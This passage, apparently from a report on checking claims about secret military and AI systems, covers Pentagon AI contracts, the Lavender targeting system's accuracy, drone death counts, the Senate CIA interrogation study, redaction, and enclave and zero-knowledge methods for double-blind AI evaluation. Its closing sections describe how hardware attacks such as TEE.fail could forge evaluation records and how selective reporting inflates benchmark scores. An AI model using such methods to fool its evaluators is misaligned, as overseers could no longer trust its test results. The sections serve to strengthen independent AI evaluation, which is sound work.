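Toh and Ayoub based much of their March 2026 study on two public databases, USAspending.gov and the Federal Procurement Data System. They compared how fast the 100 largest defense contractors had grown. In fiscal 2025 Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance towers, received $912 million in defense revenue and Palantir $903 million, a record for each. Since 2016 Anduril's revenue had typically grown by 143 percent a year and Palantir's by 54 percent. Both are still small compared with Lockheed Martin, which received $76 billion.

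The study's total for AI spending is less solid. A companion piece, the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), says that the Pentagon has allocated at least $75 billion to AI-driven programs since 2016. The study says only that forecasts suggest costs "could surpass" that amount. Its five largest examples add up to about $75 billion, but several are spending ceilings or plans. They include the $22 billion ceiling for the Army's headset, which the Army never came close to spending, and $25 billion for the whole Golden Dome missile shield, which will need much besides AI. The appendix lists an Army agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion, under which the Army had committed only $71 million. The true total could also be far higher than $75 billion, because the figure leaves out secret programs.

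Other records are missing too. Toh and Ayoub couldn't find a database entry for a 2023 Palantir contract with Special Operations Command worth up to $463 million, although the Pentagon had announced it. Records of purchases through resellers don't always show who developed the technology. The Watson Institute at Brown University found that large technology firms also get big subcontracts through little-known intermediaries.

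Some records disappear after publication. The Pentagon removed records of contracts for drone and satellite surveillance, some related to Maven, and of one contract for an intelligence-sharing system. The only public record of that contract was a copy that the research group Tech Inquiry had saved. In February 2026 the government shut down the Federal Procurement Data System, the only one of the two databases that listed the "other transaction" agreements common in military AI. Anyone who finds a useful record should therefore save a copy the same day.

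Even a complete contract database would show little about performance. Toh and Ayoub write that the entries give few details of a contract's purpose or progress and don't show whether the vendor met the specifications. Their evidence on performance comes from other sources, including Bloomberg's accuracy figures for Maven. Rising revenue shows that officials want a product, but as with the Army's headset, that doesn't mean it works.

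Contract records are more useful for finding out whom to ask. The study lists a contract worth up to $50 million for Scale AI to test and evaluate large language models. Scale AI also labels training data for the Army and won a contract to build a planning tool that uses such models. A reporter could ask whether the company has tested its own work or a competitor's.

### Asking for a test report

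Records released under the Freedom of Information Act sometimes contain the evidence a checker needs. The Pentagon's public reading room has a memo, Department of Defense (2014), on the Air Force's version of the intelligence system that caused the Army so much trouble. A new software release had slowed the system so badly that the Air Force turned off the new applications to keep its missions going. Operators found the system hard to use, and it failed its reliability requirements. The memo describes these failures as part of a trend of poor results and links them to problems dating from 2010.

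A single document like this can be better evidence than a dozen interviews because it records an official tester's verdict on a named version at a known date. But requests for such documents often fail. Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon withheld key details of Google's work on Maven.

A narrow records request is more likely to succeed. A request for "all records about Maven" could take years, while an agency can quickly look for the report of a particular test in a particular month. The law also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. So a requester can ask separately for the number of trials, the passing score and the date it was set, which the agency may have to release even if it withholds the result.

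### Counting the civilians killed by US drones

In June 2011, John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that US counterterrorism strikes had not caused a single collateral death in nearly a year. The government published no figures that outsiders could use to check his claim.

Five years later, the US government released totals in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). It counted 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and the end of 2015, which killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) points out that the data cover manned aircraft and special operations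 raids as well as drones, although people usually call them all drone strikes.

ODNI acknowledged that outside groups had counted more non-combatant deaths, from just over 200 to slightly more than 900. Averaged over 473 strikes, the official figures come to one death for every four to seven strikes. The outside figures range from two deaths for every five strikes to almost two per strike.

ODNI offered three explanations for the gap. Secret intelligence might show that someone an outside group had counted as a civilian was a fighter. Officials also had video, intercepted communications and informants, while outside groups relied mainly on news reports and some field research. And terrorist groups might have planted false stories in the local press.

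All three are plausible, and each would make the outside counts too high. ODNI also admitted that it is hard to count the dead in places investigators can't safely reach, but it gave no specific reason why its own count might be too low. One possible reason is that analysts may classify a man's body using the same intelligence file that wrongly described him as a militant before the strike. That would be like testing a detector against its own labels. ODNI said that it counted people as non-combatants when there was too little evidence that they were combatants, and that it did not treat every man of military age near a target as a fighter. These rules are sensible, but they don't help when the evidence that someone was a combatant is wrong.

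The American Society of International Law (ASIL) observed that the summary didn't say when or where the strikes took place, so outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right. The 2016 total also can't settle whether Brennan was right in 2011, because we don't know how many of the deaths, if any, occurred in the year his claim covered.

A list of strikes with dates, places and deaths would have resolved much of the dispute. Suppose a local reporter had recorded five farmers killed in a village. If the official list showed five combatants killed there that day, the two sides would disagree about who the men were, and the reporter could go back and ask people who knew them. If the list showed no strike there, either another country's forces had killed the men or the official count was incomplete.

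Where the disagreement was about identity, someone needed to see both the secret files and the outside groups' interviews. The intelligence committees or the inspectors general could have compared the two for 50 strikes picked at random. They could also have hired a cleared outsider, an expert who holds a clearance but doesn't work for the program.

The next official report, covering 2016, counted 53 strikes and one non-combatant death, according to Reason's *Obama Administration's 2016 U.S. Kill Count Outside "Hostile Areas"*. Just Security quotes the report's statement that there were no discrepancies with "credible reporting" from outside groups. Officials decided which outside reports were credible, so without a list of the ones they rejected, the statement is weak evidence that the two methods had finally agreed.

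### Lavender's 90 percent

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. Their report, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to press reports that Toh and Ayoub cite, Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, using clues such as how often they changed phones and who else was in their chat groups. It marked as many as 37,000 people.

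In a passage reproduced on iSideWith, the officers said that intelligence staff measured Lavender's accuracy by manually checking a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. The staff found that it was right about their links to Hamas 90 percent of the time. The army then approved its sweeping use, about two weeks into the war.

This is a better description of a test than most officials have given for Maven. The staff drew the sample at random from people Lavender had marked, so the 90 percent measures precision. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such link. If the sample had contained 300 people, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 2,600 to 5,100.

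Those errors could come from a system with a very low false-alarm rate. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so 3,700 mistakes would mean Lavender wrongly marked only about one person in 600.

The sample raises more serious doubts than sampling error. We don't know how the staff decided which answers were correct. If they checked Lavender's choices against the same phone data Lavender had used, they would have repeated many of its mistakes. They might also have counted a clerk or a police officer as a correct answer, because Hamas ran Gaza's government and a link to Hamas doesn't by itself make someone a fighter.

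The test also may not have covered the last step, finding the person. According to Common Dreams, one officer told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. The army then bombed whoever had the phone, along with his family. A check of the target's file could have marked such a case as correct. These errors probably became more common as the war went on and people fled, shared phones or lost them. The 90 percent figure would also stop applying if the army lowered the score at which Lavender marked someone.

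The 3,700 is not an estimate of how many people the army killed by mistake, because the army didn't necessarily strike everyone on the list, and a strike on a home could kill many people who were never on it.

A careful human check might have caught some of the errors. But one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, according to Longreads (2024). That check would leave every wrongly marked man on the list. Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Split among 100 analysts, the longer check would have taken each of them 62 hours, so the army could probably have checked targets much more carefully, even in wartime.

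The army disputes this account. It said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* in International Business Times UK. The Conversation reports that the army called Lavender "simply a database". The army has also said that analysts verify each target against other intelligence. Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. The dispute may be partly about wording, since a database that ranks people by score could do what the officers describe.

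The officers' account is strengthened by the fact that they described things they had taken part in, and that several of the details reflect badly on them. But anonymous sources can exaggerate, and readers can't tell how much of the system each officer saw. The Guardian's story was not an independent source, because +972 had shared its accounts with the paper (Fortune, 2024). Later investigations are stronger evidence. Toh and Ayoub cite several which found that the army applied its checks unevenly, and that some analysts accepted one piece of human intelligence where they would normally have needed two.

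*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense research institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. That is true of the error rate, but the army could explain how that rate was measured without revealing how Lavender works. It could publish the size of the sample, the rule for a correct answer and the evidence the checkers used.

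### The leaked test of Gorgon Stare

Gorgon Stare was a set of cameras for the Air Force's Reaper drone, meant to watch a whole town at once. The public claims about it were much like those about Maven, though it wasn't an AI system. David Deptula, a retired general, said it was many orders of magnitude better than the sensors then in use. A January 2011 Washington Post article included the phrase "we can see everything".

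The Air Force's own testers had already found otherwise. Their first seven flights produced unusable images, according to Infowarrior's *"DO NOT" Field Gorgon Stare, USAF Evaluation Says*. After 20 more flights, they concluded in a draft memo dated December 30, 2010, that Gorgon Stare was neither operationally effective nor suitable, and they recommended against fielding it until the Air Force fixed seven serious problems.

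Winslow Wheeler, a defense analyst and frequent critic of Pentagon spending, obtained the memo with one email and one phone call. He reported in CounterPunch (2011) that the cameras could track vehicles but not people, and that the infrared images were poor at night. He also reported that pictures reached one type of ground station 12 to 18 seconds late, and that a software error sometimes produced the wrong coordinates, so troops could have attacked the wrong place.

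The program office objected that the testers had gone beyond the system's specifications, and that the system's designers had expected flatter ground with more vehicles. The objection may be a fair defense of the contractor, but it is also a good reason not to send the system to Afghanistan. FlightGlobal reported that Deptula blamed the testing process and human error.

The leak forced the Air Force to answer in public. The memo became news on January 24. The next day an Air Force spokesman, Johnson (2011), said that it was a draft that testers had revised in January, and that the new version listed three issues, all with fixes in place. The Air Force was fielding the system because commanders had asked for it.

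This reply was much easier to check than "we can see everything". A member of Congress could now ask for the January memo, an account of what had happened to the other problems, and records of the flights that showed the fixes worked. Without those, an outsider couldn't tell whether engineers had solved most of the problems in a few weeks or officials had stopped listing them. Wheeler understood that the final report was fundamentally unchanged.

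A bad early test also doesn't show that a system will stay bad. Pentagon testers judged the Predator drone neither effective nor suitable in October 2001, but US forces soon came to depend on it.

### Why leaks and press releases don't give a rate

Officials mostly announce successes, while leaks mostly reveal failures because people seldom risk their jobs to report that a system works.

Suppose the military has 100 secret AI systems, of which 70 work. Officials announce half of the successes, and insiders leak a fifth of the failures. The public hears of 35 successes and 6 failures, a success rate of 85 percent. Now suppose officials become more secretive and announce only a tenth of the successes, while insiders become angrier and leak two-fifths of the failures. The public hears of 7 successes and 12 failures, a success rate of 37 percent. The true rate is 70 percent in both cases, but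 nobody can work it out from the public reports without knowing how much officials and insiders each leave out.

Some official releases are less biased, because the law requires them whether the news is good or bad. In one report on the Global Hawk surveillance drone, DOT&E found that a communications payload worked well but that one version of the aircraft was not effective for near-continuous surveillance. The removal of DOT&E's annual reports from its website therefore matters more than the removal of as many press releases would.

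An outsider who wants to estimate what share of systems work should start with a list compiled without regard to success or failure, such as the testing office's oversight lists, which the Project On Government Oversight has posted. Suppose a researcher takes 150 programs from such a list and finds public verdicts on 40, of which 25 are favorable. The other 110 might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the share that are effective could be anywhere from 17 to 90 percent. Each further verdict, good or bad, would narrow that range by about two-thirds of a percentage point.

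## Reporting a finding that rests on secret evidence

An outsider who counts public verdicts on secret systems still has to decide how much weight to give each one, because the reviewers saw evidence that readers can't see. The agency under review usually controls what the reviewers may declassify. It can delete a passage to keep information from an enemy or to avoid embarrassment, and readers can't tell which from the black bars on the page.

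### How far a verdict should move an outsider

Suppose an outsider gives a system even odds of working, and a watchdog that approves 90 percent of working systems then approves it. If the watchdog has poor access and hears mostly from the program's own staff, it might also approve 60 percent of failing systems. Out of 100 working systems and 100 failing ones, it would approve 90 working and 60 failing, so only 60 percent of its approvals would be right. With good access, it might approve only 10 of the failing systems, and 90 percent of its approvals would be right.

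| | Poor access | Good access |
|---|---|---|
| Working systems it approves | 90% | 90% |
| Failing systems it approves | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that a system works after approval | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that a system works after rejection | 20% | 10% |

As a formula:

odds after approval = odds before × (share of working systems approved ÷ share of failing systems approved)

A finding from the watchdog with poor access multiplies the odds that the system works by 1.5, and one from the watchdog with good access multiplies them by 9. Someone who first thought the system had a 20 percent chance of working would raise that to 27 percent in the first case and 69 percent in the second.

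Nobody knows these percentages for a real watchdog. Readers have to guess them from what the watchdog saw, and if a report leaves that out, they can't choose between 60 and 90 percent. The table also shows that criticism from a watchdog with poor access is much stronger evidence than its praise, because it seldom criticises a system that works.

A second approval helps only if it rests on different evidence. If two watchdogs with poor access separately approved a claim, the probability that it is true would rise from 50 to 69 percent. If both relied on the same briefing, the second approval would add nothing.

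### What a public summary can safely hold

Auditors can describe their access and their results without revealing a system's weaknesses. An audit of Maven's targets might publish a summary like this one, in which all the details are invented:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How often did Maven recommend a target that wasn't what its label said? |
| Records sought and refused | The auditors asked for 300 files. Central Command refused 30. |
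| Number of cases | 270 |
| Method | The auditors chose targets at random. Two analysts who hadn't seen Maven's labels judged each site. |
| Range of results | Between 1 and 5 percent of the labels were wrong. |
| Dissent | One of the five auditors thought the analysts relied too heavily on old images. |
| Who redacted it | Central Command removed four pages. The auditors objected to one of the cuts. |

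The refused files can greatly change the error rate. Suppose the auditors found six wrong labels in the 270 files. If all 30 refused files were labeled correctly, the error rate for the 300 would be 2 percent. If all 30 were labeled incorrectly, it would be 12 percent. Without the second line of the table, readers wouldn't know that the published range could be so far off.

An enemy would learn little from this summary, because it doesn't reveal which targets Maven gets wrong, or in what weather. Those details belong in a classified annex. If even the range is too sensitive, the auditors could publish only whether the system met a threshold officials set in advance. A program whose existence is secret is harder to report on, because the question alone could reveal that it exists.

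### Twenty claimed successes

The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA interrogation is the fullest test by a legislature of secret claims about effectiveness. After the September 11 attacks, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons. It subjected at least 39 of them to "enhanced interrogation techniques", which included waterboarding and keeping people awake for up to 180 hours. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, concluded that the CIA had tortured people. Torture is wrong and illegal even if it produces intelligence, but the committee also tested the CIA's claim that the techniques worked.

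The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) examined 20 of the successes, such as foiled plots and captured terrorists, that the CIA had most often and most prominently credited to its interrogation techniques. The CIA had said that the techniques produced "otherwise unavailable" intelligence that saved lives. Committee staff compared each claim with the agency's own cables, emails and reports, and concluded that all 20 were wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases, the detainee's information had nothing to do with the success. In the others, the government already had the information from another source, or the detainee had given it before the CIA used the techniques.

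Like the NSA's 54 terrorism cases, these 20 can't give a success rate for the whole program. But the CIA itself relied on these examples, so the program would be hard to defend if they failed scrutiny.

Politicians soon overstated the finding. Reid (2014), in *CIA Oversight Report*, told the Senate that the program had "got us nothing, except a bad name". Feinstein, who spoke next, was more careful, saying the study did not claim that detainees never provided intelligence, only that the techniques had not produced the otherwise unavailable intelligence the CIA described.

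The study also shows how one source can look like several. According to the committee, CIA staff gave inaccurate information about the techniques' effectiveness to the agency's inspector general, who included it in a 2004 review. The CIA gave similar information to the Justice Department, which relied on it in legal opinions, and to reporters. Someone who saw all three agree might have thought three separate checks had confirmed the claim.

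### The fight over access

The committee's staff went through more than six million pages between 2009 and 2012. They had wanted the CIA to send the documents to the Senate. Feinstein (2014), in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, says the CIA instead had the staff work in a building it leased in northern Virginia, on a computer network it ran. The CIA hired contractors to read every page more than once before the staff could see it, and the documents came without an index.

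In 2010 the staff noticed some documents had disappeared. The CIA had removed roughly 920 documents or pages in two batches. Feinstein said CIA staff first denied this, then blamed contractors, then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) gives a more innocent explanation for the May 2010 removals. It says someone had released the files by mistake before lawyers could check whether the president might claim a right to withhold them. The CIA later returned most of them. The board also found no signed agreement on when the CIA could look at the Senate's side of the network.

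The lack of an agreement caused a worse dispute in January 2014. The committee's staff had obtained drafts of an internal CIA review, which Feinstein said supported findings that the CIA officially disputed. CIA employees searched the Senate's side of the network for the drafts, and the agency reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. The CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, or caused others to, and that the agency's report to the Justice Department was based on inaccurate information. CIA director John Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders, as Dilanian reported for the Associated Press.

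The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) is a good model of a short public summary. It gives the allegations, the possible violations of law, the findings and the number of employees involved on a single page. It also says that the investigators did not examine the Senate staff's conduct. The inspector general prepared it within two weeks of finishing the classified report, *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014). The CIA did not approve a redacted copy of that report for release until August 2023.

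The committee then had to negotiate over what the public could read. In August 2014 the Obama administration returned the study's summary with 85 percent of the text declassified. Feinstein objected that the deletions hid the support for the findings. After four months and more than 400 requests from the committee, the figure rose to 93 percent. The Director of National Intelligence led the declassification with several agencies, including the CIA, so the agency under review helped decide what to withhold.

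The percentage of a document that is redacted is a poor guide to the importance of what is hidden. Seven percent of a 500-page summary is about 35 pages, which could be mostly names or could include the best evidence for a finding. The full study, at more than 6,700 pages, stayed classified.

### What the rebuttals add

The committee thought that the CIA's claims held up in none of the 20 cases, but the agency's reply, CIA (2013), judged them right in substance in 19. It found the claims consistently accurate in 11 cases, a single imprecise statement in four, and errors or imprecise language that didn't change the main point in another four. In the last case, it acknowledged that the CIA had several times mischaracterised what the information achieved, including in a speech by President Bush.

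The two sides were partly answering different questions. The committee tested whether the techniques had produced intelligence that was otherwise unavailable. The CIA mainly defended the value of what it had learned from detainees. It took no position on whether it could have learned the same things another way, which it said would "forever remain unknowable". That position is reasonable, but it means the CIA had no grounds for its original claim to the Justice Department that the intelligence was unavailable by other means.

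The CIA also conceded that it had never comprehensively and independently analyzed whether the techniques worked, and that the contractors who helped design them had assessed their effectiveness. In *The CIA's Torture Report Response*, Zenko asks what basis officials had for calling the program necessary and successful.

The CIA's reply also contained mistakes. The agency's *Note to Readers of The Central Intelligence Agency's Response* (2014) corrected the number of relevant misconduct investigations from 29 to 13. The agency also admitted confusing the order in which two detainees gave information, which matters in a dispute about who revealed what first.

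Six Republican senators on the committee re-examined 17 of the 20 cases in their dissent, *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014). They found some inaccurate claims by the CIA but thought many of the committee's own claims were wrong. They objected that the study gave no credit for information that confirmed or explained what the CIA already had.

One of the dissenters' best points concerns Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first detainee, who helped to identify Jose Padilla, an al-Qaeda operative. The committee noted that he did so in April 2002, more than three months before the CIA used the techniques that the Justice Department had approved. The dissenters replied that by then interrogators had kept him awake for 126.5 of the previous 136 hours. The Justice Department later classed long sleep deprivation as an enhanced technique, so it is misleading to treat his statement as free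 of coercion. But this doesn't show that sleep deprivation made him talk, because FBI agents were questioning him at the time and, according to the committee, were trying to build rapport.

The dissenters also criticised the committee for interviewing no CIA officials. Feinstein explained that a criminal investigation had put possible witnesses at legal risk, and that the CIA would not tell its employees to take part. The staff instead used records of earlier interviews, many of them conducted by the inspector general. The dissenters said the committee could still have held interviews after the investigation closed. The lack of interviews probably matters more for judging why a detail seemed important to an analyst than for establishing the order of events, for which cables from the time are better evidence than memory. Because the dissent is public, readers can see which findings the missing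 interviews affect.

The study took more than five years, and the dissenters cite a CIA estimate that it cost over $40 million. Few AI systems will get that much scrutiny, but an auditor could copy the method on a smaller scale by asking officials for their 20 best examples of a system's success and checking each one against the logs.

### When the public gets only a title

On September 23, 2025, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General announced its *Evaluation of a Classified Program FY 25-1*. The public page gives the report's title, date and number, and a notice that no redacted version is available. Readers can't tell whether the program involves AI, what the evaluators asked or whether they got the records they wanted.

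Whether such silence is a bad sign depends on how officials decide what to release. Suppose they publish 80 percent of favorable reports and 20 percent of unfavorable ones. If the watchdog has good access, as in the earlier example, its report stays secret for 26 percent of working systems and 74 percent of failing ones. A reader who started at 50 percent should then lower the chance that the system works to 26 percent. But if officials withhold everything about a program whatever the verdict, the silence isn't evidence either way. Such blanket secrecy seems more likely here, since even the program's name is secret.

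The Pentagon's testing office has produced two editions of its annual report, a public one and a fuller one for officials and Congress. The fuller edition is marked "controlled unclassified information", a label for sensitive material that isn't classified. A public edition can mislead readers if it doesn't show where material was left out, because they may assume the testers found no faults beyond those it reports. The office could avoid this by listing the programs and subjects it omitted.

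Delay can also keep a finding from readers when it would be most useful. Stewart and Ali reported that in July 2026 more than two dozen senators asked to receive, within a week, an unclassified account of the strike on the school in Minab. The Pentagon replied that its investigation was ongoing. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the investigation had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release until after the midterm elections on November 3. If that is right, the delay is hard to justify on security grounds, because an enemy could learn as much from the report after the elections as before them.

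### Reports that AI helps to write

Congress also depends on reports that the Pentagon writes about its own programs, and officials have begun to use AI to draft them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described loading "all the papers" into an AI tool and having it draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Another official, Jacob Glassman, said he had asked a short-staffed team to produce a report, which he didn't name, with GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal.

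Fortune cites GAO figures showing that the number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Some arrive late, and a sound AI draft delivered on time could be more useful to a committee than a human-written one a year later. But Michael compared only the hours, not the errors and omissions in the drafts.

Omissions are the harder problem. A model that drafts from a set of papers can leave out a failed test because nobody gave it the test report, and the draft may read just as smoothly. Staff who spend 200 hours on a report may notice that a document is missing or call the unit that ran the test. Some of those hours are wasted on formatting, but the rest may include the only check anyone makes of the program's claims about itself.

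A committee could ask the Pentagon to list the documents it gave the model, identify the official who checked the draft, and provide a source for every figure. An aide could then pick 59 figures at random and trace each one. If all 59 were right, the aide could be 95 percent confident that no more than one figure in 20 was wrong. To look for omissions, the aide would need to compare the documents the Pentagon gave the model with a separate list of the program's tests, from the testing office or the contract.

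## Proving a test result without revealing the model or the test

An aide needs access to the underlying records to trace the figures in a report, and most people will never have that access. But cryptography and specially built chips might let an outsider confirm that a particular model earned a particular test score without seeing the model or the test.

The vendor and the evaluator both have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem. The vendor wants to protect the model's weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. The evaluator wants to protect the test, partly because the questions may be sensitive and partly to keep the vendor from training on them.

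Usually one side gives up its secrecy, nearly always the evaluator, who sends the test questions to the vendor's computers. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights to keep a test secret.

### The sealed test, step by step

The method starts with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, gives 64 characters whether the file is a sentence or a huge model. Changing a single weight in the model produces an entirely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to make a second file with the same string. A vendor who publishes a model's fingerprint therefore reveals almost nothing about the model but can't later swap it for another without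 anyone noticing.

A sealed test could then run like this:

1. The vendor publishes the fingerprint of the model and its settings.
2. An independent body publishes the fingerprint of the sealed test set, including the answer key. It first mixes in a long random number, so that nobody can guess a question and check the guess.
3. One side starts a secure enclave, an area of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read.
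4. Both sides check a signed list, produced by the chip, of the software running in the enclave.
5. Each side sends in its files in encrypted form. The software recomputes both fingerprints and stops if either differs from the published one.
6. The model answers the questions, and a scoring program that both sides have approved marks them.
7. The enclave releases the score and a signed record containing the fingerprints, then erases everything else.

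Suppose a detector labels 870 of 1,000 sealed images correctly, a score of 87 percent. The standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points, so the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about two points either way. On other images of the same kind, the detector would probably score between 85 and 89 percent.

The score reveals very little about the model or the test. A count of correct answers out of 1,000 has only 1,001 possible values, or about ten bits of information, while a large model's weights take up more than a trillion bits. The two sides could safely release four counts instead of one: launchers found, launchers missed, other vehicles flagged and other vehicles passed. The four counts would be much more useful, because overall accuracy is not very informative when launchers are rare.

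The record should also show how many times the vendor has taken the test. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and then published only the best result. If 27 versions, all truly 87 percent accurate, took separate 1,000-image tests, the best would score about 89 percent by luck. The independent body can prevent this selective reporting by numbering every run and publishing the list, including failures.

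### What happens inside the enclave

The enclave's security starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip also takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as that layer loads, and signs the list of fingerprints.

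That list is useful only if both sides know what the software does. Ideally they use open-source software, so each side can rebuild it and check whether the fingerprint matches. They also disable remote login so that nobody can change the software after the check.

The vendor's own code is harder to handle because it may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let the vendor hide parts of it, provided a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations. These are basic steps, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can hide parts of the scoring method in the same way.

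In 2024, the software nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran a trial using GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a secret test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest writing and approving the code.

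The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from a safety test owned by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the model's answers.

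The pilot fell short of the full design. Rewriting Gemini to run entirely on open-source components was too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Outsiders couldn't rebuild an exact copy of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the chip's report, so Google controlled part of the checking as well as the model and the cloud. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a score, so the public learned nothing about Gemini's safety.

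A person with physical access to the machine may also be able to defeat the chip's protection. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia says the protection on its H100 chip doesn't cover "sophisticated physical attacks". In October 2025 university researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. With the right key, a cheat could sign a false record. For a military test, the two sides could reduce this risk by keeping the machine in a guarded room that neither can enter alone.

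### Replacing trust in the chip with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that their colors differ without telling him which is red. Ben puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. Ben is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

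Proofs about AI models also rely on random checks. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a vendor says that tables A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns, multiply to give C. Redoing the calculation in the ordinary way takes a trillion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

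This takes only 300 million, and if C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems apply more elaborate checks of this kind to the whole calculation, and disguise the numbers so that the checker learns nothing about the weights. They produce a file that anyone can verify later without trusting a chip.

These proofs have recently become practical for large models, though they still require a lot of computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which proves that a reply came from a model the provider had committed to in advance. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model normally. *Maverick* (2026), which uses a different method, reports that proving one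 token (a word or part of a word) after a 1,024-token prompt took 58.8 seconds on one H100 chip, and checking the proof took about 21 seconds.

Processing prompts in batches is faster. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 prompts for a model with 400 billion parameters, or about nine seconds per prompt. At that rate, one chip would take about two and a half hours to process a test with 1,000 questions as long as those prompts and one-token answers, such as "yes" or "no".

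Solberg's own system proves whole replies from a 32-billion-parameter model. A 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents to prove, so 1,000 of them would cost $64. But this system is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

This overhead is low for a test but high for everyday use. If a platform needed 1,000 chips to run its models, it would need at least 70,000 to prove every answer with FlashProve. It could prove a random sample of answers instead. Weaker checks take much less computation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reveals only a few randomly chosen parts of the calculation. It produces evidence in milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. But a single check can miss cheating, and each check reveals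 some of the weights, so the method is a poor fit for a secret model.

FlashProve and Solberg's system also convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different runs. In one of Solberg's tests, the converted model's first choice for the next token matched the original's only 86 percent of the time. The proof applies to the converted version, so the military would have to field that version.

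Another drawback for secret tests is that the vendor normally sees the questions, because it has to run the model on them to make the proof. The score is still trustworthy if the vendor published the model's fingerprint before seeing the questions, but the evaluator can't safely use the same questions to test the next version. An enclave avoids this problem, so it is probably the better choice when good test cases are scarce or classified. The vendor could also generate the proof inside an enclave, in which case a compromised chip might leak the questions but couldn't produce a false score.

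### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Arms-control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. A country that agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead has to convince inspectors that the container holds a real one. The radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals details of its design, which the country won't share.

In the 1990s, experts from the United States, Russia and elsewhere began developing detectors with an "information barrier". The detector measures the radiation, compares it with an agreed threshold or with readings from a known warhead, and shows only a green or red light. As with an enclave, both sides have to trust the electronics. The host worries that the device might secretly store the measurements, and the inspectors worry that someone might have rigged it to show green.

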